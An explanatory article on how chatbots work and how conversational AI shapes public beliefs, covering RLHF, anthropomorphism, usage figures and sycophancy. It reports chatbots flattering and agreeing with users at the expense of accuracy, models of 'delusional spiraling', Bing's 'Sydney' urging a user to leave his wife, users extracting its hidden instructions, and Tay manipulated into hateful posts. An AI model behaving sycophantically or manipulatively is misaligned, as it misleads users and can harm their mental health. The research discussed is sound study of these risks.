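# Chatbots and the Public: How Conversational AI Changed What People Think AI Is, and the Risks of Mass Conversation with Machines

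## How AI became something anyone can talk to

A chatbot is a product that lets people talk to a computer program in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, comes from the American company OpenAI, which opened it to the public on 30 November 2022 and counted about 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. Before these products, most people met artificial intelligence (AI) indirectly, through software that recommended films or screened what appeared on their social media. Now they can ask it questions, argue with it and tell it their troubles. Researchers, doctors, courts and legislators have been trying to work out how this affects people's idea of AI, their beliefs and decisions, their attachments and mental health, and politics. They also want to know how much chatbots help people who mean harm.

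### How a chatbot produces a reply

Every such product runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict what comes next in text and then train further to answer requests. The Computer History Museum, in its exhibit on chatbots, compares the first stage to the predictive text on a phone, on a far bigger scale. The training text contains more than a trillion words, which would take one person about 50,000 years to read without a break. At each point in that text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable.

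To write a reply, the program computes the probabilities for the next word, picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process, several hundred times for a reply of a few paragraphs. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. A fluent falsehood can be as probable as the truth, so chatbots give wrong answers in the same assured prose as right ones. Many chatbots now also search the web and add the results to the text that the model continues, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

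After the first stage of training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer the person writing to it. The second stage fixes this, and OpenAI (2022) described it in the post that introduced ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Next, the company generated several replies to the same message and had trainers rank them by quality. It used the rankings to build a second program, a reward model, which scores replies by predicting how highly a trainer would rate them. Then, over several rounds, it adjusted the chatbot to favour replies with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

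OpenAI illustrated the result with a trick question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, a sibling model trained to follow single instructions, wrote a cheerful account of the visit. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then went along with the premise. OpenAI chose the example itself, but it shows the kind of behaviour the trainers were rewarding.

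A reward model learns whatever the raters prefer, including their weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT was wordy because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can arise in the same way. If raters with mistaken views choose replies that endorse those views a little too often over replies that correct them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and each further round of training makes the chatbot more likely to agree. Little in the process corrects this, since this kind of training had, in OpenAI's words, "no source of truth".

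Chatbots can learn to flatter users even if the company doesn't intend it, though commercial signals can make the problem worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Two more layers sit between the model and the user, both controlled by the provider, the company that runs the chatbot and can see, filter and change its conversations. The first is the system prompt, a block of hidden instructions placed ahead of the user's first message. It may give the chatbot a name and a manner, rule out certain subjects or supply today's date. Because the model continues the instructions and conversation as one text, the provider can change the chatbot's behaviour for every user overnight by rewriting a paragraph, with no new training. The second layer consists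 of separate filters that may check the messages. OpenAI had one running at launch to warn about or block some unsafe content, and expected it to miss some unsafe messages and flag some safe ones.

The software around the model also gives a chatbot its memory. A model by itself keeps no record of a conversation, so the software feeds the earlier messages back through it at every turn to keep the exchange coherent. For memory across chats, the software stores notes about the user or retrieves passages from old conversations, and adds them to the text at the start of a new one. OpenAI began adding this feature to ChatGPT in 2024.

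Memory and a personality written into the hidden instructions give a provider most of what it needs to make an AI companion, a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or character with a lasting relationship to the user. Replika and Character.AI are products of this kind. Many people also use general-purpose chatbots as companions, though they weren't designed for it.

### From ELIZA to LaMDA

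People were confiding in computer programs long before the programs worked well. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, which he described in print in 1966. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for key words and applied fixed rules, without using training data or making predictions. It often turned the user's statement into a question, a technique Weizenbaum borrowed from a school of psychotherapy. According to the Computer History Museum, users attached emotion and meaning to these exchanges even when they knew that the program understood nothing.

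That alarmed Weizenbaum. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) quotes his later judgement that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He based this on what he had seen around him, not on measurements. His observation gave the field a term it still uses, the ELIZA effect, for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it produces fitting language. The effect is one form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human.

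Weizenbaum had worried about how programs might affect their users. Microsoft ran into a different problem in 2016, when users manipulated Tay, a chatbot it had put on Twitter. Tay was an English-language version of Xiaoice that used previous conversations to shape its responses, and some users deliberately fed it abuse. After 16 hours it was producing hateful posts, and Microsoft had to take it down.

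Language models improved quickly after 2017, when Google researchers devised the transformer, a design that processes text in parallel and so made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. Google and others built chatbots on such models, but according to the museum, most of them kept their systems private while they worked on the faults and risks. The public could read about these chatbots but very rarely use one.

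In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's unreleased conversational model, LaMDA, said publicly that he believed it was sentient. Nearly everyone who joined the dispute that followed argued from transcripts. Google replied that the evidence did not support him, put him on leave and dismissed him the following month. Most AI researchers who commented agreed with Google's assessment. But the conversations had persuaded Lemoine even though he knew roughly how the system worked, much as ELIZA had captivated people who knew what it was.

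### The release of ChatGPT

Technically, ChatGPT was a modest step. OpenAI started with a GPT-3.5 model finished in early 2022 and trained it further, using nearly the same methods as for InstructGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, published at launch, treated the chatbot as part of that series, alongside a new model for following instructions. Developers could already use models of this type through a programming interface. OpenAI announced ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to gather feedback on its strengths and weaknesses, and ran a contest with up to $500 in credits for people who reported problems.

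The access was new, because anyone with a browser and an account could type a sentence into a box and get an answer for free. A Bloomberg article in the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT one year on* (2023) described AI as having moved from working inside other products to being the product itself. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, told Bloomberg that people at business events in 2022 asked what artificial intelligence was, and that a year later they were asking whether it would take over the world. Ghosh and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's release fixed conversation as the medium of AI in the public mind, although much of the most useful AI, such as the systems that predict protein structures or the weather, is not conversational.

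An open conversational interface is a chatbot that anyone can use and that accepts any request in ordinary language. Three of its properties are relevant to almost everything researchers have found since.

People can type anything into OpenAI's chatbot, including a request for a recipe, a legal question, a confession or a plan for a crime. Unlike the designers of a bank's telephone menu, OpenAI could not know in advance what people would ask for. The chatbot may refuse some requests, but only if somebody has anticipated that kind of request.

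Anyone can use conversational AI without technical skill, and providers have limited means of telling a curious adult from a child, a person in crisis or a fraudster. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the ease of use that opens the technology to beginners also lets people with no expertise make convincing fake images of others.

A chatbot usually gives a single reply, as a person would, while a search engine returns a list of pages that often disagree and leaves the reader to compare them. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this conversational form invokes the ordinary norms of dialogue, such as cooperation and trust, so that users treat the output as the word of a competent speaker even when they know a machine produced it. Their paper is a position piece based on other people's studies, and it gives good reason to expect such an effect but provides little information about its size.

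The first widely publicised shock came within three months. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and early users soon got it to reveal its hidden instructions, which gave its internal name as "Sydney". Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to a handful of turns, saying that long ones could confuse the model. By then hundreds of thousands of people were testing the product at home, whereas LaMDA's transcripts had come from inside one company.

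### How many people use it

The user totals come from OpenAI, which first counted monthly users and later weekly ones. *Why ChatGPT Is the Fastest Growing Web Platform Ever* (Chow, 2023) reported that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. By that November it had 100 million weekly users. The weekly figure reached 700 million in July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It reached 900 million in late February 2026.

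On 31 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion "active users". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that this total covers all of the company's products, including its programming tool Codex. On 29 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, repeated that figure on 2 November.

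These are counts of accounts and browsers more than of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, whose institutions include OpenAI and Harvard. The company counted logged-in users by their credentials and everyone else by browser cookies, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could be counted twice. Nobody outside OpenAI has a reliable estimate of the overlap. The bar for "active" is also low. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, one message in seven days is enough, so the total includes both people who asked for a single recipe and people who talk to the chatbot for hours every night.

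The audience is enormous, even after a generous discount for double counting, and it has spread well beyond the early enthusiasts. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's first users were disproportionately men, that the gender gap had narrowed dramatically by mid-2025, and that growth was faster in lower-income countries. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* also gives 950 million monthly users for Gemini in July 2026. Scale matters for the risks because, with 1.2 billion users, a reaction that affects one in 100,000 each week would affect 12,000 people.

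### From asking to delegating

Until recently, chatbots only replied with words, and it was up to the user to act on them. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, which are agents, or programs that carry out tasks for a user over hours or days with little supervision. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user has closed the chat. Users direct it by talking or typing, as they would with ChatGPT. They also choose its name, and it appears as a colourful, fuzzy character.

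On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots worldwide to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. A Dot may notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or see that a recently bought television has dropped in price and start a refund request once the user approves. These approvals have real consequences, and a user who has come to trust a chatbot's advice will presumably approve its proposals without much scrutiny too. That is a guess for now, since the product is weeks old and the large study of ChatGPT use ends in July 2025.

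### The kinds of evidence, and where each is weak

No single method can show how talking with machines is affecting a billion people. Researchers have used at least eight methods, and several of the field's apparent contradictions come from comparing results obtained by different ones.

| Kind of evidence | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Reasons to expect an effect | Gives no frequency or size |
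| Surveys | What large samples of people report thinking and doing | People misremember, and heavy users may have differed from others before they began |
| Press, forums and other public text | Words that people chose for themselves, with dates | Neither people who post nor stories that editors pick are typical |
| Conversation records | What users really typed | Providers hold most of the data, and automatic classifiers do the sorting |
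| Randomised experiments | Cause and effect | Most are short, and providers soon replace the models under test |
| Clinical reports and lawsuits | Detailed histories of severe harm | Nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm, and a legal complaint gives one side |
| Incident reports | Proof that something can happen | Totals depend on who notices and who reports |
| Tests of safeguards | Whether a protection holds against chosen prompts | Real users try other prompts, and the product changes |

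A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. Usually one group is a control, which gets no treatment or does a neutral task. It would be unethical to deliberately expose people to a serious risk of psychosis or suicide, so evidence about the worst harms has to come from case histories and conversation records.

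The records also have gaps. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that the study by Chatterji and colleagues leaves out business accounts, under-18s and anyone not logged in, and that its classifiers can misread nuanced or multilingual conversations. Such misreadings matter most when what researchers are looking for has a low base rate, meaning that it is uncommon in the population under study. If a sign of crisis appears in one conversation in 1,000, a classifier that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would, in 100,000 conversations, flag 99 of the 100 real cases along with 999 false ones. About ten of every eleven flags would be mistaken.

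## Why people respond to a chatbot as to a person, and how agreement can mislead

ELIZA's users and Blake Lemoine knew they were dealing with a program and still responded to it much as they would to a person. Psychologists and philosophers explain this differently, and they disagree most about whether the response depends on what a user believes about the machine. If it doesn't, teaching people how chatbots work will do little to change the response.

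### Why people treat a program as a person

The best-known explanation, called "computers are social actors", came out of experiments that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues ran at Stanford University in the 1990s. In the founding experiment of 1994, a desktop computer taught students some facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on the machine that had taught them, and ten others did so on an identical machine in another room. People usually judge someone more kindly to their face than behind their back, and the students did the same with the computer, giving it an average score of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one. They did this even though the computer had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer".

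Participants in these experiments insisted that they had not been polite to a computer. In a 2000 review of the work, Nass and Moon therefore ruled out anthropomorphism as the cause, by which they meant a conscious belief that a machine has human traits. Reeves and Nass argued in *The Media Equation* that human brains evolved in a world where only people talked, and have not had time to evolve a separate reaction to machines that do. On this view, everyone should respond socially to computers, however much experience they have with them.

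That prediction has not held up well. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the politeness experiment from the original script with 132 people, and both groups gave an average score of 5.7. The result is not conclusive, because people today may assume that two computers share data and so may have been polite to both. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them, and cites a three-week study in which participants felt less and less close to a chatbot friend. But a machine that calls itself "this computer" is a far weaker stimulus than one that says "I" and remembers a user's name. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), which takes Heyselaar's result into account, still treats the core assumption as valid within limits. Social responses to machines therefore seem common, but they are probably neither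 universal nor permanent.

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that how strongly people anthropomorphize depends on three things about them. First, people know human minds better than any other kind, so they reason from them unless a better basis comes to mind. Second, they want to predict what is around them, and attributing intentions to an erratic machine helps them do so. Third, they want company. A lonely person should therefore see a chatbot as more like a person than someone who isn't lonely does, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier experiments that suggest this. A user who understands the program should see it as less like a person, although Lemoine's case suggests that understanding offers limited protection.

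Designers can also influence how strongly people respond to a chatbot as to a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes anthropomorphism, a user's interpretation, from anthropomimesis, a designer's imitation of human features. A provider can strengthen the response by giving its chatbot a name and a sympathetic manner, even if its users stay the same.

Neither account does much to explain why people believe what a chatbot tells them, but the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation helps. In his theory, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them. They expect the speaker to say what he believes and has grounds for, to tell them enough, to keep to the point and to be clear, and they use these expectations to fill in what he leaves out. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacist whether two medicines can be taken together, and the pharmacist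 mentions only drowsiness. The customer reasonably concludes that there is no more serious danger, because a cooperative pharmacist would have mentioned it. A customer who gets the same reply from a chatbot will probably draw the same conclusion, but the model may simply have produced a plausible-sounding paragraph that left out a more serious danger.

In 2023, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and two colleagues proposed that a chatbot plays a role. Its training text is full of characters, and the provider's instructions and the conversation so far give it a part to continue. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object before answering questions about it, but a chatbot can play without choosing one, because it only has to produce answers that fit the earlier ones. If the user asks it to generate its final answer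 again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. By the same reasoning, the Bing chatbot that told Kevin Roose it loved him could have been continuing a love scene without feeling anything.

These accounts are compatible, but they predict different things. If the response is automatic, disclaimers should barely affect it, and lonely and contented users should show it about equally. If Epley is right, it should vary with users' loneliness and knowledge. Grice's theory ties the error to the form of the reply, so a paragraph of advice should mislead people more than a list of conflicting passages, even if they are sure the machine feels nothing. Shanahan's account concerns the chatbot's behaviour. The chatbot's opinions and stated feelings should shift with the story it and the user have built up, and a new conversation may produce a different character.

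Few studies have tested these predictions against one another. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a general-knowledge task in which users' belief that a chatbot was intelligent predicted changes of mind better than their belief that it was conscious. This result fits Grice's theory better than one based on feelings and companionship. It also suggests that being persuaded by a chatbot and becoming attached to it may need separate explanations.

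Not everyone addresses a chatbot as a person. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot inside a web browser. Some phrased questions as they would to a human, because they thought the system responded like one. Others wrote long descriptions or broke a task into short commands, each based on their own idea of how the program worked.

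### The case against the chat form

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the chatbot format itself causes harm. In their account, three design choices make answers seem authoritative and lead users to exercise less judgement of their own: chatbots give one answer at a time, hide how they arrived at it and demand no skill from the user. Employers and other institutions then make chatbots routine or compulsory, investment flows towards them, and alternatives become harder to find, so people rely on them still more. The eventual results, they argue, are lost skills, weaker relationships, displaced workers and concentrated economic power.

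A chatbot's single reply, unlike a page of search results, shows no trace of what the model left out. Chatbots rarely indicate that an answer is open to dispute. They tend to end by offering several ways to continue, which makes users feel in control but treats the answer as settled. A user who wants to object has to work out how to phrase the challenge, and may get much the same answer again.

The support for this chain is uneven.

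| Link in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Chatbots usually give one answer and don't show what they left out | Anyone can observe this in the products |
| Different models give similar answers | Researchers have measured this, for some kinds of request |
| The conversational form makes people trust an answer more | Mostly argued, with help from studies of older systems |
| Users think less for themselves | Measured in some settings, but not traced to the chat form |
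| Institutions make use compulsory | Examples from workplaces |
| Investment crowds out alternatives and deepens reliance | Argued |

The interviews by Seymour and colleagues give some support to the third and fourth links. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but felt no need to open them. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they frequently blamed their own wording. But the group was small and mostly young women, and the study did not compare Copilot with a search engine, so it cannot show that conversation caused any of this.

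Some of the research on lost skills that Ghosh and colleagues cite concerns AI that doesn't converse, such as a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. If skills fade there too, the cause may be handing over the task, whether or not it involves conversation. In the paper's table, chatbots built on language models are the only type of AI strongly associated with all nine categories of harm, but Ghosh and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement. No study they cite follows the same people or institutions from the first link in the chain to the last.

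Defenders of chatbots reasonably reply that the same conversational form opened expert knowledge to people without technical skill. Someone who can't read a tax statute or write a database query can describe the problem in everyday words and keep asking until the answer makes sense. Ghosh and colleagues partly agree. They see real benefits for language learners, people with certain disabilities and people who struggle with ordinary computer interfaces, and they say they object to the dominance of one form.

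Chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise do, which is seldom to read ten sources carefully. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research showing that people often type their existing opinion into a search engine, looking up "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and get results that match. They do not notice the slant or correct for it. Search results are therefore also selected in ways users do not see, partly through their own queries.

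Still, the people who gain most from a plain explanation are often the least able to spot a mistake in it. The reply strongly supports letting people ask in their own words, but it doesn't justify answering them with one confident paragraph. Among other remedies, Ghosh and colleagues propose chatbots that offer several perspectives and show their sources, which would still let people ask in their own words. Their best-supported complaint is therefore about the single confident answer, a default setting that providers could change.

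### How agreement turns into confidence

A chatbot's single answer is more dangerous if the chatbot tends to agree with the user. When a user proposes an idea and the chatbot agrees, the user becomes more confident and states the idea more firmly. The chatbot then continues from a conversation that includes the firmer claim. This can happen even if the user isn't foolish.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times as likely that evidence is if the idea is true as if it is false. Suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance and thinks the chatbot would agree with a true idea 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. Each agreeing reply is then 1.5 times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false.

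One such reply raises the belief from 10% to about 14%. Five raise it to 46%, and a sixth raises it above 50%. After ten, the odds are about 57.7 to 9 (57.7 is 1.5 to the tenth power), which is a belief of about 86.5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the user is wrong about the chatbot. If it agrees with everything, it is as likely to agree with a false idea as with a true one, so the multiplier should be 1 and the belief should stay at 10% however many times it agrees. A chatbot that behaved as the user supposed would have disagreed with a false idea about four times in ten. Each disagreement would have divided the odds by four, so six agreements and four disagreements would have lowered the belief to about 0.5%.

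The user has also counted ten replies as ten independent pieces of evidence. They all come from one model in one conversation, so the later replies may only repeat the first. If they do, then even with a fairly honest chatbot, the user should give the belief the same probability after the tenth reply as after the first, about 14%.

### A formal model of the loop

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop on a computer in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user applies Bayes' rule perfectly and is trying to decide between two answers to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation, vaccines are safe, and the user initially gives each answer a 50% chance of being true.

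Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts, like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability that the researchers set in advance, it is sycophantic and reports whatever would most strengthen the view she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
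4. The user revises her belief, assuming that the chatbot is always honest.

Each reply shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 (60 divided by 40), as in the worked example. A user who starts at even odds needs only twelve more replies on one side than on the other to reach 99% confidence. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds, and they ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy.

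With an honest chatbot, such spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common when as few as a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and when all of them were, half the users ended up convinced of the falsehood. The chatbot in the model does not aim to persuade anyone. But once chance gives one view a small lead, the user voices it more often and receives more support for it, so most conversations move towards certainty in one direction or the other. The researchers also tried a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic one did at every level.

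Two obvious remedies helped but did not solve the problem. The first was to stop the chatbot from making up facts, but a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which true facts to report. With two facts to choose from, it has at least one that supports the falsehood 64% of the time, whereas an honest chatbot picking at random would report such a fact 40% of the time. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with sycophancy.

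The second remedy was to warn the user. An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but must estimate from the conversation how often this one is sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy. They were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but became less common from 60% upwards, because constant flattery is easy to detect. The chatbot that kept to true facts did more harm to informed users than the one that invented facts, probably because selective truth is harder to recognise. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics in which a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the strategy.

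The paper's title makes the danger to informed users sound larger than it is. If a user starts at 50% confidence and is right about how the chatbot might behave, Bayes' rule limits the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of a falsehood to at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. If she assumes the chatbot is honest, that chance can be as high as 1 in 2. A warning that people fully understood and acted on would therefore remove most of the risk in this model. Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates still matter with so many users. They also point out that real people who notice the flattery don't always discount it, and that some welcome it.

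The model's main limitation is that the simulated user gets evidence only from the chatbot. Real users can check what it tells them against their own experience and what friends and doctors say. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a related model in which strong enough outside evidence can reverse a spiral. If that is right, isolation matters as much as flattery, and the person most like the simulated user is one who has stopped discussing the idea with anyone else. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) summarises another model, by Gallacher, in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, and spirals develop faster.

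It is also unclear where real chatbots fall on the scale. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rough estimate of 50% to 70% sycophantic replies, based on a test by Fanous and colleagues. But Batista and Griffiths report that in the same test, models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The simulation shows that sycophancy can make a careful reasoner certain of something false, but it can't show how often this happens.

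### The loop in longer conversations

Doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, and several researchers think a loop of this kind is responsible. Dohnány and colleagues compare it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. When they refer to a chatbot's beliefs, they mean its capacity to play someone who has them. They simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot, and found that each made the other more paranoid. No human took part, so this is evidence about how chatbots behave, and only weak evidence about people.

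Other researchers suspect that agreement is only part of the cause. Dupré reports in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* that a group of psychiatrists has proposed an "amplification spiral" of three features: the chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, tailors its replies to the user's history and avoids contradiction. A reply that uses the user's vocabulary and builds on their ideas may feel like independent confirmation from a like-minded person. The psychiatrists call this a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it yet.

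Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for mutual influence between users and chatbots in more than 390,000 messages from 19 people, many of them members of a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. An account in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but its effect on them lasted longer. The largest cumulative effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

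Shanahan's account would predict this, because a model continues whatever role the conversation has established. Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves this pattern out, since their chatbot starts afresh in each round. The pattern suggests that long conversations carry a risk of their own. Like most studies of records, however, the analysis by Mehta and colleagues can't establish cause. It shows that one kind of message tends to precede another, but something outside the chat, such as a run of sleepless nights, might cause both.

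*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticizes accounts based on sycophancy for treating the danger almost entirely as a matter of false beliefs. People affected may also stop sleeping, withdraw from friends or spend whole days with the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues concede that their model covers none of these behaviors.

### What scale adds

People got bad advice before chatbots, but it came from many different people. Suppose 1,001 people each ask a different adviser the same yes-or-no question, and each adviser has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Some people will get the wrong answer, but the majority will almost certainly get the right one, and anyone who compares notes will discover that the advisers disagree. If everyone instead consults the same adviser, who is right 60% of the time, there is a 40% chance that they all get the same wrong answer. Comparing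 notes then makes them more confident in that answer, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes. Their replies vary with the user's wording and the model's random choice of words, so users do not all receive exactly the same errors. But even a modest correlation between advisers' errors removes most of the benefit of having many advisers. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors is 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average of a million advisers' estimates is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

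A chatbot with a wrong fact about a drug pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, while a sycophantic one pushes each user towards what that user already thought. Batista and Griffiths proved that these pushes can cancel out. In their model, the chance that someone puts forward an idea equals the probability they give it, and the chatbot responds with examples that fit the idea. If 1,000 people each give an idea a 10% chance of being true, about 100 of them end up convinced that it is true and the rest that it is false. The average belief is still 10%, although hardly anyone is still in doubt. Chandra and colleagues' most sycophantic chatbot had a similar effect, leaving half its users sure of the truth and half sure of the falsehood. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment with 557 people, an ordinary chatbot raised confidence without bringing people closer to the answer.

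The cancellation fails if people voice ideas more often than they believe them. The user in the worked example does this by putting forward an idea with a 10% chance of being true ten times in a row. People who try out a hunch on a chatbot often do the same, since they ask about the idea because they doubt it. If everyone did so, the average belief would rise along with each individual's. Even a stable average doesn't help if errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, since one person who wrongly stops taking a medicine is not offset by another who becomes surer that it works.

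Competition between providers helps only if their models make different mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues point out that companies train their models on much the same text, with similar methods and designs, so the models may make the same mistakes. They cite a test by Jiang and colleagues in which models from several families were asked for a metaphor about time, and all gave one of two answers. Similar metaphors don't prove that the models share factual errors, which would have to be tested separately.

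Textbooks and news agencies also spread errors to many readers, but critics can read a printed mistake and correct it in public. A chatbot repeats its mistake in millions of private conversations, in slightly different words each time. A provider can, however, fix a shared fault for everyone at once. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people when it withdrew its over-agreeable update in April 2025, but this did not undo the beliefs that some of them had already formed.

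## What people think a chatbot is and how they think it works

A user who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers has less reason to doubt them than one who knows it composes them word by word. Nothing in the chat window shows which belief is right. Most of what researchers know about such beliefs comes from surveys in the United States, supplemented by interviews and a few experiments.

### What the word "AI" brings to mind

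In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words which technology they think of first when they think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned language models or generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, pictures or sound.

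These answers partly support Ghosh and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT established conversation as the medium of AI in the public mind. Chatbots were the most common answer by a wide margin, but about seven in ten people gave another answer or none. Pew had never asked the question before, so nobody knows how many people would have said "robots" in 2021.

The share of adults who told Pew they had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. The one-point rise in 2026 is hard to interpret because Pew dropped a short preamble from the question that year. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots in particular also grew quickly, from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

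About half of the adults in the 2026 survey did not use chatbots. But people also encounter language models in other products without choosing to. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 10% weren't sure whether they did.

### What people think happens when they send a message

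The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the pollsters Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults in August 2025 what chatbots do and how they work, and published the data. Punya Mishra of Arizona State University analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). While 86% said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, only 28% chose the best description of what a chatbot does when it gets a question, which is that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes each answer.

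Random guessing among the four answers would be right 25% of the time, so the public did barely better than chance. Far more people chose the database answer than chance would explain, which suggests that many picture a chatbot this way.

A language model doesn't look up its answers in a table, though it's understandable that people think so now that many chatbots search the web. Even when they do, the model writes the reply itself and can misreport the page. Unlike ELIZA, a language model doesn't follow a script. People help to train the model but don't type its answers.

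The poll also asked how AI systems learn to write. 39% correctly said that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote rules for them to follow and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Programmers don't write such rules, and although trainers do write sample answers, these are used only after the model has learned from the text. Older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules, which describes how most of the software in their lives has worked.

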